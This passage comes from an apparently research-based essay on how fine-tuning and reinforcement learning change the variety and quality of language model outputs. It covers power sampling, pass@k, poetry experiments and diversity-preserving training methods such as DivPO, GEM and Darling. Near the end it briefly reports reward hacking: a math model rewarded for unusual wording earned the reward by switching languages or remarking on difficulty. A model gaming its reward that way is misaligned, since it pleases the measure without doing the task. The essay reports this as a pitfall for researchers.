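If reinforcement learning mostly makes good solutions more likely, a different way of sampling might do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) draws replies with probability proportional to p(y)⁴, where p(y) is the base model's probability of the whole reply. This method, called power sampling, favors replies that are already likely under the base model.

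Lowering the temperature has a similar aim to power sampling but works on one token at a time. Suppose one opening always leads to the same solution, which has a probability of 40%, while another leads to three solutions with 20% each. With an exponent of 2, lowering the temperature gives the openings weights of 0.4² and 0.6², which favors the second. Power sampling squares each solution's probability before adding them up, so the weights are 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, which favors the first opening and the most likely solution. Because software can't list every possible reply, Karan and Du's algorithm repeatedly rewrites part of a reply and uses the base model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the change. It generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

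The table shows one-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO version had trained only on mathematics.

| | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, lowering the temperature alone produced about two thirds of GRPO's improvement, and power sampling produced 87% of it. With more than one attempt per problem, power sampling solved more problems than the GRPO model, and with many attempts it matched the base model.

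Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, got weaker results from power sampling with newer models. Their baseline was ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already includes some of the benefit of a low temperature. On MATH-500, power sampling added only 18% to 27% of what reinforcement learning added. On 120 AIME problems, a variant of power sampling did not improve Qwen3-4B's results, while reinforcement learning nearly doubled its pass@1. So sharpening the base model's distribution may be enough on easier problems but not on hard ones.

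At 256 attempts, however, the base model had caught up, solving 61.6% of the AIME problems compared with 61.4% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's token whenever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. This hybrid achieved about nine tenths of the trained model's gain in pass@1 and solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Much of the higher average therefore depends on relatively few token choices, and a model can make them without losing as many solutions as it would through ordinary training.

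### What pass@k cannot detect

Pass@k depends only on how often a model is right, so it doesn't measure how much the model's correct solutions differ. Two models that solve a problem equally often have the same pass@k on it, even if one always uses the same method and the other uses five.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) show in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics, either with GRPO or by having it imitate its own shortest correct solutions. GRPO lowered token entropy and the number of different answers per problem, while imitation raised both. Among correct solutions, the GRPO model's wording was about 15% less varied. The two models still solved almost the same share of problems when given 32 attempts at each, 96.9% with GRPO and 97.2% with imitation. With only 100 problems, the test could have missed a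 difference of two or three percentage points.

Comparing trained models only with each other can also mislead. On harder problems with one attempt, the original model did at least as well as the GRPO model, and imitation made the model worse. GRPO's lead over imitation therefore didn't show a gain in ability. Rath and colleagues tested only one small model that already followed instructions, so other models may not change in the same directions. The limitation of pass@k follows from its formula, so it applies to any model.

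A fall in pass@k is therefore evidence that correct answers have become rarer on some problems, but it is weak evidence of how much answers vary in content. The distinction matters to a teacher who wants several ways to solve an equation, but not to an engineer who needs one program that works.

### Proofs of open theorems

Models trained heavily with reinforcement learning have since proved major open theorems. Lucky guessing can't explain a proof if a computer has checked every step.

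Such a proof doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the size of the base model, long computations, software tools and human guidance may all have helped. A direct test would give the base model the same problems, tools and computing power. The reinforcement learning experiments described above weren't such a test, since they used open models with at most 32 billion parameters on problems with known answers. Outsiders could run the test only if a developer released the base version of a model that proves new theorems.

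Because such proofs are long, a base model that could already produce a solution may also almost never do so. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raised the success rate per step to 95%, the model would complete the proof about once in 170 attempts and have a 78% chance of completing it at least once in 256. Only the trained model could prove the theorem in practice, even though the base model could already write each step.

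## The best of many attempts in writing and ideas

No program can check whether a poem or a product idea is excellent. Someone has to read the replies, so the value of a rare excellent reply depends on how much reading it takes to find it.

### The cost of reading

In an earlier example, a scoring error in the reward model cut the share of excellent replies from 2% to 0.7%, while the share of useless ones fell from 70% to 25%. Suppose a writer can use either the base model, from before this change, or the tuned model, from after it. The writer needs five seconds to judge a useless reply and a minute to judge any other.

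| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first reply is usable | 30% | 75% |
| Average number of replies read to find an excellent one | 50 | 143 |
| Reading time at one minute per reply | 50 minutes | 143 minutes |
| Reading time if useless replies take five seconds | 18 minutes | 110 minutes |

The tuned model is better for someone who wants a usable reply quickly, and the base model is better for someone who will keep reading until they find an excellent one. Being able to reject bad replies quickly helps more with the base model, because most of its replies are obviously useless.

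A writer who already has an adequate reply should keep reading only if an excellent one would be worth more than the time it takes to find. If the improvement is worth ten minutes, as it might be for an email, searching isn't worthwhile with either model. If it is worth an hour, searching is worthwhile only with the base model.

Readers also make mistakes. Suppose the writer recognizes every excellent reply but mistakes 5% of the serviceable ones for excellent. Then 59% of the replies the writer picks from the base model are excellent, compared with 16% from the tuned model, because the tuned model produces far more serviceable replies to misjudge.

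All of this depends on the assumed 2% and 0.7%. In the version of the example with accurate scores, 28% of the tuned model's replies were excellent, so the writer would find one after reading about four.

### Steering a base model

*Cyborgism*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, recommends that AI safety researchers use base models to aid their own thinking instead of building AI systems that do research independently. It argues that variance is harmful for the developer of a mass-market chatbot, who needs to improve the worst replies, but valuable for someone who wants the best outputs, even if they are rare.

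This proposal relies heavily on the user, who generates several continuations of a text with a tool called Loom, deletes the weak ones and continues from a good one, so the text grows as a tree of branches.

Selecting one paragraph at a time requires much less reading than selecting among complete texts. Suppose a text has four paragraphs and is excellent only if all four are. If 2% of the base model's texts are excellent, each paragraph has a success rate of about 38%. A reader who selects each paragraph in turn reads about 11 paragraphs on average, whereas reading 50 complete texts means reading 200. For the tuned model, with 0.7% excellent texts, the average is about 14. Selecting by paragraph therefore removes most of the base model's advantage, provided that the reader can recognize a promising paragraph and that both models are equally easy to steer.

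Base models may be easier to steer than tuned ones. According to *Cyborgism*, a small change can send a base model's text in a new direction, whereas a tuned model's text tends to be hard to move away from its usual patterns. This fits the earlier observation that text-davinci-002 often returned to the same ending after a researcher changed words in the middle of a reply. But the case for steering base models relies on argument and users' experience, without measurements of how good the resulting texts are.

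### Gwern's account of poetry

In *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard*, the essayist Gwern Branwen, who also wrote *Generative AI mode collapse*, describes trying to get one poem out of many models. The notes begin in 2022, when Gwern wanted GPT-3 to complete "This Last Pain", a 1930 poem by William Empson. GPT-3 could not rhyme reliably. The later text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT could, but Gwern gave up after finding that they could now "only rhyme" and that sentimentality had replaced the darkness and creativity of earlier models.

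The published drafts show both kinds of failure. One early draft switches to completing other poems and reproduces William Carlos Williams's "This Is Just to Say" almost word for word. Another tells of a box that Empson supposedly buried in a school garden. The drafts from text-davinci-003 stay on the subject, but most turn to hope, faith or acceptance.

This is one experienced reader's testimony, and it doesn't clearly separate base models from tuned ones. Gwern puts the drafts labeled "davinci-001" under a warning about base models, but OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-001 by imitation. Of the earlier models Gwern praises, only code-davinci-002 was a base model.

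In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern argues that dull chatbot prose shows only a lower bound on what the underlying model can write. Gwern also asks why GPT-3 fiction from June 2020 still reads so well when GPT-4 is far better at programming. Gwern is right about the lower bound, because a few poor samples can't rule out rare good ones. But people usually publish the samples they like best, so comparing published GPT-3 fiction with a chatbot's typical reply compares one model's best outputs with another's average.

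Gwern's later experience also counts against the idea that good machine poetry needs a base model. Gwern reports that good machine poetry returned in late 2024 and 2025 with tuned models that reason before they answer, larger models, and efforts by AI companies to reduce mode collapse. Gwern finished the Empson project in late 2025 by having four tuned models propose ten ways to continue the poem, criticize and rank them, and revise the best. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the winning idea, and another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, selected it.

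### Letting models do the reading

By April 2026, Gwern had also handed most of the selection to the models. *Elegy in a Craneyard* (2026) describes how several of them wrote a poem about the container cranes in the Port of Oakland. Gwern asked for 20 candidates at a time, each revised at least three times and rated by the models. The models combined the best candidates into new versions, and Claude chose the version to work with. Gwern began reading closely only after that, and made a handful of further edits. Gwern still finds almost all chatbot poetry unsatisfying and "strikingly impoverished" compared with GPT-3's, so the success depended on the elaborate procedure.

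With this method, selection takes mostly computing time, and a low rate of excellent replies matters much less. But the models that do the selecting have to pick the replies a good reader would like.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests, then compared the average ratings with scores from language models, reward models and AI judges. The models' scores matched people's ratings less well when the replies were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

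The first drop is partly a statistical effect. When replies are nearly equal in quality, random differences between raters account for more of the variation, which lowers the correlation even if the judge is as accurate as before. Even so, an AI judge can throw out bad poems more reliably than it can choose the best of ten good ones, and if it undervalues unusual work, it will discard some of the rare replies the user hoped to find.

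### Experiments with base and tuned models

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) was an early comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The models wrote reviews of a coffee machine by invented customers, completed the sentence "Grace Hopper was", and wrote about the head of a startup. The chat model kept using names such as Emily and Samantha, and its statements about Hopper formed a few tight clusters, while the base model's were more scattered. When Mohammadi steered the chat model's text away from its usual reply, the model returned to it. The base model also had higher token entropy.

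The study defines creativity as variety in wording and meaning, so these results show that the base model's reviews were more varied, not that its best ones were better.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks where unpredictability is itself useful. They compared Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions: Meta's own and three from successive stages of the Tülu 3 training recipe. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all the tuned models gave 7 far too often. The base model also gave 7 most often, but its answers were much closer to uniform. When asked for sequences of ten numbers, the tuned models most often avoided any repetition, which truly random sequences rarely do.

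The models also played two games against an opponent that knew the probability of each of their moves. In rock paper scissors, the opponent always played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the most likely hiding place. The table gives the results for the models with 70 billion parameters.

| | Rock paper scissors: wins minus losses, in percentage points | Hide-and-seek: rounds won |
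|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 86% |
| Base model | −15 | 76% |
| Tülu after SFT | −21 | 53% |
| Tülu after DPO | −34 | 35% |
| Tülu after reinforcement learning | −34 | 33% |
| Meta's tuned version | −50 | 31% |

SFT made the model slightly more predictable in the first game and much more predictable in the second. DPO made it more predictable still in both, and the final reinforcement learning stage changed little. The model did lose ability, although a program that needs a random move can use a random number generator instead.

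The poetry contest is more relevant to the upper tail, because its purpose was to find the best poem instead of the average. The base model and two tuned models each wrote five four-line poems on each of four everyday topics, including coffee and sleep. People compared pairs of poems on originality, pleasantness, or personal preference. West and Potts then ranked the 15 poems on each topic.

| | Base model | Meta's tuned version | Tülu, final version |
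|---|---|---|---|
| Most original poem | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant poem | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Most preferred poem | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The base model won all four originality contests, which would happen only about once in 81 tries if the three models were equally original. Readers' preferences were almost uncorrelated with originality (−0.08) but moderately correlated with pleasantness (0.34), so a reward model trained on such preferences would favor pleasant poems.

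The preference results fit a low average with a wide spread. The base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, but one of them came first in one of the four contests, about as often as would be expected by chance if the three models were equally good. Four contests are too few to establish this pattern, and each poem was compared only about eight times per contest. Five poems per model are also too few to reveal rare successes. If 2% of a model's poems are excellent, a set of five will include one only about 10% of the time.

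### Counting replies worth reading

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two replies as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names counts as the same story. They trained a classifier to make this judgment and applied it to replies from 20 tuned models, each sampled ten times per prompt on 1,100 prompts at a temperature of 1.

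A second score, called utility, combines variety with quality on a scale up to 10. Repeated ideas earn no credit, and later replies count less because users may not read that far. The weighting is based on a user who has an 80% chance of asking for another reply after each one, and so reads five on average. In the reading example, such a user would find an excellent reply about 9% of the time with the base model and 3% with the tuned one.

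| Model | Distinct replies out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct replies, but they were poor enough that GPT-4o had higher utility. The smallest Gemma model had the highest utility of all 20 models. Larger models did better on the first reply but lost that advantage as users asked for more replies.

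The utility score gives no credit for repeated ideas, so it misses an excellent version of an idea if the model has already presented that idea badly. It is therefore more useful to someone choosing a holiday destination than to someone looking for the best-written story. The test also included no base models, so it can't show how many distinct replies fine-tuning removed.

On 100 of the prompts, the researchers compared three of the models with eight people, who each wrote one answer. The models' answers varied less than the people's when sampled independently, but roughly matched their variety when the researchers kept asking for a different answer in the same conversation. A tuned model may therefore still be able to produce ideas that it rarely offers first, and a user can find them by asking for another answer, without having to read much.

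### When the best ideas come from tuned models

The strongest evidence for tuned models comes from a study that scored the best ideas as well as the average. *Ideas Are Dimes a Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023) compared 200 ideas from university students with 200 from GPT-4 for new products that college students might buy for under $50. GPT-4 wrote half of its ideas after seeing examples of good ones. Potential customers then said how likely they would be to buy each product.

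The average purchase probability was about 40% for the students' ideas, 47% for GPT-4's and 49% for those GPT-4 wrote after seeing examples. GPT-4, a tuned model, wrote half of all the ideas but 35 of the 40 with the highest ratings. Raters found the students' ideas slightly more novel.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) studied short stories by about 300 people. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Readers rated stories by writers with access to five ideas about 8% higher for novelty than stories written alone, and 9% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most and the most creative writers gained little, so the spread in quality narrowed in this experiment.

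Stories by writers with access to one GPT-4 idea were also about 11% more similar to one another than stories by people who wrote alone.

Both studies compare AI with people, or people who had AI help with people who didn't. Neither compares GPT-4 with its base version, which might have produced even better ideas among many more bad ones. The tuned models nearly always won the one-on-one comparisons of Olmo 3 stories described earlier, but this doesn't show which model's best story in several hundred would be better. In the co-writing experiment, writers accepted davinci's suggestions about as often as text-davinci-003's, but nobody rated which model made the best suggestions.

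None of the experiments in this section ran a direct test, which would collect several hundred replies from a base model and from a fine-tuned version of it, using the best available prompt for each. People who did not know which model wrote each reply would rate them all, and researchers would compare the top few percent from each model and the reading time needed to find them.

### One user and many users

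Similar replies can leave a single user with fewer useful options. They can also make a population's ideas more alike, even when each person asks only once and is happy with the reply.

Suppose 100 people each ask for a story idea. One model can produce ten equally likely ideas and another can produce 1,000, and all the ideas are equally good. Each person does equally well with either model, but the group gets only ten different ideas from the first and about 95 from the second. This repetition also hurts individuals when an idea has to stand out, as with a business name or an entry in a writing contest, because with the first model about ten other people in the group would have the same idea.

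Asking for another answer in the same conversation may not solve this problem. If the model gives everyone the same second and third ideas, each user sees more variety while the group's ideas remain alike. *NoveltyBench* tested this method but compared answers within each conversation, not across users.

Using a different model may not help much either. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured the similarity of their embeddings, on a scale where 1 means the same content. In 79% of cases, replies from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe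 a collection of phone cases.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers overstate how similar the replies are. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference. But two replies to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues identified replies that expressed different ideas and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower figures for pairs of different models are therefore what we would expect if their replies expressed different ideas.

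Some sameness remains after this correction. In the original data, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% were that similar, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas.

The problem persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between replies from the same model. Of the 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river, so two people who each received one at random would both get a river about 65% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

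Neither study measured how much people's own answers to these requests would vary, and people have compared time to a river since ancient times. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts, but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

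## Attempts to regain variety without losing quality

Several remedies have made fine-tuned models' replies more varied with little or no loss of average quality, and a few have improved both, so variety and quality are not strictly opposed. The effect on the best replies is less clear, because only averages are reported for most of the tests.

### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature of text-davinci-002 produced nonsense before it produced much variety. To see why, suppose a model gives 99% probability to one good next token, 0.1% to each of nine other good ones, and spreads the last 0.1% over 10,000 tokens that make no sense there.

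| Temperature | Most likely token | Nine other good tokens | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 76% | 7% | 17% |
| 2 | 22% | 6% | 71% |

At a temperature of 1.5, nonsense tokens gain more probability than the nine good alternatives do. If every token were like this one, a 20-token reply would have about a 97% chance of containing some nonsense.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, trace the lack of variety in 14 language models to distributions of this shape. To label a token as good or bad, they made a model use it, let the model finish the text with its most likely tokens, and had another model judge the result. Many good tokens ranked low in probability, below some bad ones.

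Software can discard unlikely tokens before it picks one, but a strict cutoff loses good tokens and a loose cutoff admits bad ones. The losses also build up over a reply, so a cutoff that keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps keeps only 12% of them overall. Larger models did only slightly better. The trade-off therefore seems hard to avoid for methods that only adjust or cut off the model's next-token probabilities, but a different prompt or different training can change the probabilities the model produces.

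### Dropping the chat template

Chat software wraps each request in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, sent the same requests to five fine-tuned models with and without the template. Across nine tasks, variety was higher without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the template doubled the average distance in meaning between endings to the same short story, from 0.19 to 0.38.

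In Olmo 3, by contrast, switching off the written reasoning restored little variety on most tasks. On most tasks, telling a model to be creative while keeping the template helped less than removing the template. Raising the temperature with the template in place also had a smaller effect.

To measure how the extra variety affects quality, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template, then tested it with and without the template. They fine-tuned a second copy on plain requests. For the last row, each model wrote 32 replies to each of 805 questions, and a reward model picked the best reply to each question.

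| | Template in training and use | Template in training only | No template at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of stories | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 39% | 24% | 44% |
| Obeying checkable instructions (IFEval) | 31% | 16% | 31% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 16% | 30% | 13% |
| Rank by best of 32 replies | Second | Third | First |

Removing the template only during use made replies more varied, but the best of 32 replies got worse. The copy trained and used without a template gave more varied replies on eight of nine tasks than the model trained and used with one, and its best replies were better. Much of the lost quality therefore seems to come from the mismatch between training and use. The 805 questions are mostly ordinary requests, so the ranking may not hold for stories.

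### Asking for several replies at once

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changes the request and leaves the model and its settings alone. The user asks for five jokes, each with its probability, instead of one joke. A model that nearly always gives its most likely joke should also give its most likely list, but a typical list contains five different jokes.

This method increased variety in poems, stories and jokes by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one reply at a time. The researchers pooled 30 replies from six separate requests, so the gain isn't limited to variety within one list. People also rated pairs of replies from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

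| | One reply per request | Five replies | Five replies with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the gain came from asking for a list, not from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that the probabilities help. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them within 100 answers when simply asked for all the answers, compared with 77.6% when given the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt.

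The method lowered average quality somewhat, as did asking for a plain list, although quality fell less in larger models. Two more elaborate versions improved quality in the larger models. One has the model reason first, and the other asks for further batches in the same conversation. An AI judge gave these scores. Because they are averages, they don't show whether the best of the 30 poems improved.

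Zhang and colleagues also tested the stages of Tülu 3, the open training recipe that West and Potts used. The base model scored 45.4% on a measure of variety in poems. After DPO, the model scored only 10.8% when asked in the ordinary way, but when asked for five poems with their probabilities it scored about 30%, roughly two thirds of the base model's score.

### A narrow default or a lost ability

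Prompting can recover only what a model can still write. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes a narrow default from a loss of steerability. A model with a narrow default nearly always gives one view when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. A model that has lost steerability gives that view even when the prompt asks for another.

One study fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. The training taught the models to always pick the same side. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), their default answer moved almost completely to that side within a small part of the first pass through the data.

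Steerability declined more gradually, but it was close to zero in the final Llama-3.1 models. Reinforcement learning and DPO had similar effects, which were stronger when the KL penalty was weaker. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing an option, they lost steerability later. Some could still argue for a view after they had stopped choosing the option that matched it.

When the models failed to follow a requested view, they usually also failed to identify which of two answers expressed it. The researchers then briefly trained the Llama models on such recognition questions alone. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models' default behavior stayed largely the same.

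Such a quick recovery suggests that the models still had most of the knowledge, though part of the recovery may be due to the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial chatbots learn from far more mixed data. *Verbalized Sampling* shows that many of these chatbots still vary their replies when prompted to, so the narrow range of their default replies is weak evidence that they have lost the ability to give others.

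Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to widen the range of views a model expresses by default. A developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training penalizes departures from that target. Suppose ordinary RLHF would give one view 98% of the time and the other 2%, and the target is an even split. If their formula weights the RLHF result and the target equally, it takes the square root of each share and rescales, which gives 87.5% and 12.5%. Replies that express the same view keep their relative probabilities, so the method changes how often each view appears but doesn't improve the replies within a view. In a preliminary test with two settings, it moved an 8-billion-parameter model's views closer to the target, while reinforcement learning still changed the model's position on a separate question of values.

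### Raters' taste for familiar text

One reason why tuned models need such remedies may lie in the human ratings. Zhang and colleagues examined HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and calculated how probable a base model found each reply's tokens. People tended to rate the more probable reply as more helpful. The researchers model this as

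score = true quality + α ln p₀(y)

where p₀(y) is the base model's probability of reply y. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, in both cases with a margin of 0.07. Substituting this score into the formula for ideal RLHF gives

p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

GX-Chen and colleagues showed that replies with equal rewards keep their original ratio. But if raters favor familiar text, the more common of two equally good replies gets a higher reward and becomes more common still. Suppose two equally good jokes start with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Raising these to the power of 3 and rescaling them to total 100% gives 77% and 23%, while a power of 10 gives 98% and 2%. This would happen even if the reward model predicted the raters perfectly.

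The estimates don't indicate how large the exponent is in practice, because they use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. Equally correct replies can also differ in quality. A clear, well-organized reply may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text could be a preference for good writing. But the result agrees with West and Potts's finding that readers' preferences for poems were related to pleasantness and hardly at all to originality.

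### Preferring rare good replies to common bad ones

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, counter this pressure by changing which pairs of replies a model learns from. For each prompt, their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes a pool of replies, and a reward model scores them.
2. Replies close to the highest score form the "chosen" group, and replies close to the lowest form the "rejected" group. A setting called ρ determines how close they must be, as a percentage of the range of scores.
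3. A measure of rarity picks the rarest reply in the chosen group and the most common one in the rejected group. It can be the model's own probability for the reply, the frequency of its words, or another model's judgment.
4. The model trains on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

If p is the model in training, p_ref the model it started from, and σ the function used in the reward model's loss, then

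loss = −ln σ(β ln(p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − β ln(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)))

The loss falls when the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. In this invented pool, ρ is 30%, so replies that score 7 or higher count as chosen and those that score 3 or lower count as rejected.

| Reply | Score | Probability | Ordinary DPO | DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | Chosen | – |
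| B | 9 | 8% | – | – |
| C | 7.5 | 1% | – | Chosen |
| D | 5 | 10% | – | – |
| E | 2 | 15% | – | Rejected |
| F | 0 | 0.5% | Rejected | – |

DivPO promotes a rare good reply and suppresses a common bad one, whereas ordinary DPO can make a common good reply more common and suppress a bad one that users would rarely see. But the reply DivPO promotes may not be the best in the pool, because the setting ρ determines how far below the top score a reply can be and still count as good. A large ρ can therefore increase variety by promoting replies that are merely acceptable.

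In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to give a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. The original model named more than a tenth of these people Astrid. Every reply in the right format counts as equally good, so variety is easy to increase on this task.

| | Distinct attributes, as a share of valid replies | Replies in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24% | 46% |
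| Online DPO | 9% | 100% |
| Online DivPO, using word frequency | 54% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 100% |

"Online" means the pool comes from the latest version of the model throughout training. Raising the original model's temperature instead caused a sharp fall in quality.

Increasing variety without losing quality was harder with stories. The researchers had models suggest five keywords for a title, then had the original Llama write a story from them. With a ρ of 10%, DivPO's keywords led to stories with more distinct words than DPO's (737 compared with 708) but a slightly lower average reward (0.1625 compared with 0.1638). Higher values of ρ gave more variety but lower rewards, and no setting beat the original model on both distinct words and reward. DivPO therefore offers a better range of trade-offs than DPO, but these average rewards can't show whether the best stories improved.

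### A gentler loss for imitation

Other researchers try to prevent the narrowing earlier, during SFT. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changes how strongly training pushes down the tokens that a demonstration doesn't contain. Cross-entropy sets the strength of this push using each token's probability p. The paper's method, GEM, instead uses p^(1/β), rescaled to add up to one, which pushes likely tokens down more and rare tokens less. A β of 1 gives cross-entropy, and the experiments used 0.7.

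In the ringed-planets example, with "Saturn" as the demonstration, cross-entropy pushes down the useless reply, another quiz question, with a strength of 0.40 and each of the good alternatives, the other ringed planets, with 0.15. GEM changes these strengths to 0.50 and 0.12, so it removes the useless reply faster and the good alternatives more slowly. It would do the opposite if a good alternative were the most likely reply and the useless ones were rare.

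The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with each loss.

| | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Chat: win rate against GPT-4, one reply | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Programming: one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| Programming: 100 attempts (pass@100) | 75.5% | 82.5% |

The two models did equally well when each gave one reply, but GEM's best replies were better. In chat, when a reward model picked the best of 32 replies, GEM's win rate was 3.1 percentage points higher. This is direct evidence that preserving variety can improve the best replies without lowering the average, at least where a program or reward model can identify the best one.

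With a β of 0.7, GEM's ideal result is more varied than its data: it is the data's distribution flattened as if by a temperature of about 1.4. Some of the gain may therefore come from flattening alone. The same may be true of Klypa and Cherednichenko's altered loss.

### Multiplying quality by variety

In reinforcement learning, a developer can reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Darling, in which the model writes eight replies to each prompt. A classifier groups the replies that mean the same, and each reply's variety score is the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning. The reply's reward is this score multiplied by its quality score, so it depends on the other replies in the group, unlike in ordinary RLHF.

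Suppose six of eight replies tell the same joke, with a quality of 0.9, and the other two each tell a joke of their own, with qualities of 0.7 and 0.2. Each reply's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other seven replies that differ from it. The common joke therefore gets 0.9 × 2/7, or 0.26, while the rare jokes get 0.7 and 0.2. If the two scores were added instead, the rare bad joke would get 1.20, slightly more than the common joke's 1.19. In the researchers' own comparison, though, adding rescaled scores worked nearly as well as multiplying them.

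They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with several methods. GPT-4o judged single replies, and *NoveltyBench* supplied the count of distinct ones.

| | Win rate, single replies | Distinct replies out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality reward only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Darling had both the highest average quality and the most variety, so ordinary GRPO's loss of variety was not necessary for its better replies. But the starting model had already been fine-tuned, so the test doesn't show how much of a base model's variety the method could preserve.

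On four sets of competition math problems, Li and colleagues also measured success with many attempts. These are averages for models trained from Qwen3-4B-Base.

| | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Darling | 26.9% | 61.0% |

Darling improved both the average attempt and the best of many attempts. More varied answers are more likely to include a lucky guess, which may explain part of the gain at 128 attempts but not the gain at one attempt.

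The measure of variety needs as much care as the reward model. When the researchers rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, the math model earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on a single attempt was slightly lower than that of a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

### Numbered roles

Variety is unhelpful when a question has one right answer, so some methods let the user turn it on and off. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which adds an instruction such as "You are role 3" to the prompt. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles. A reply earns one reward for quality and another for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five. The second reward applies only if the reply passes a quality threshold based on the original model's replies to that prompt. Without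 a role number, the model answers in its standard way.

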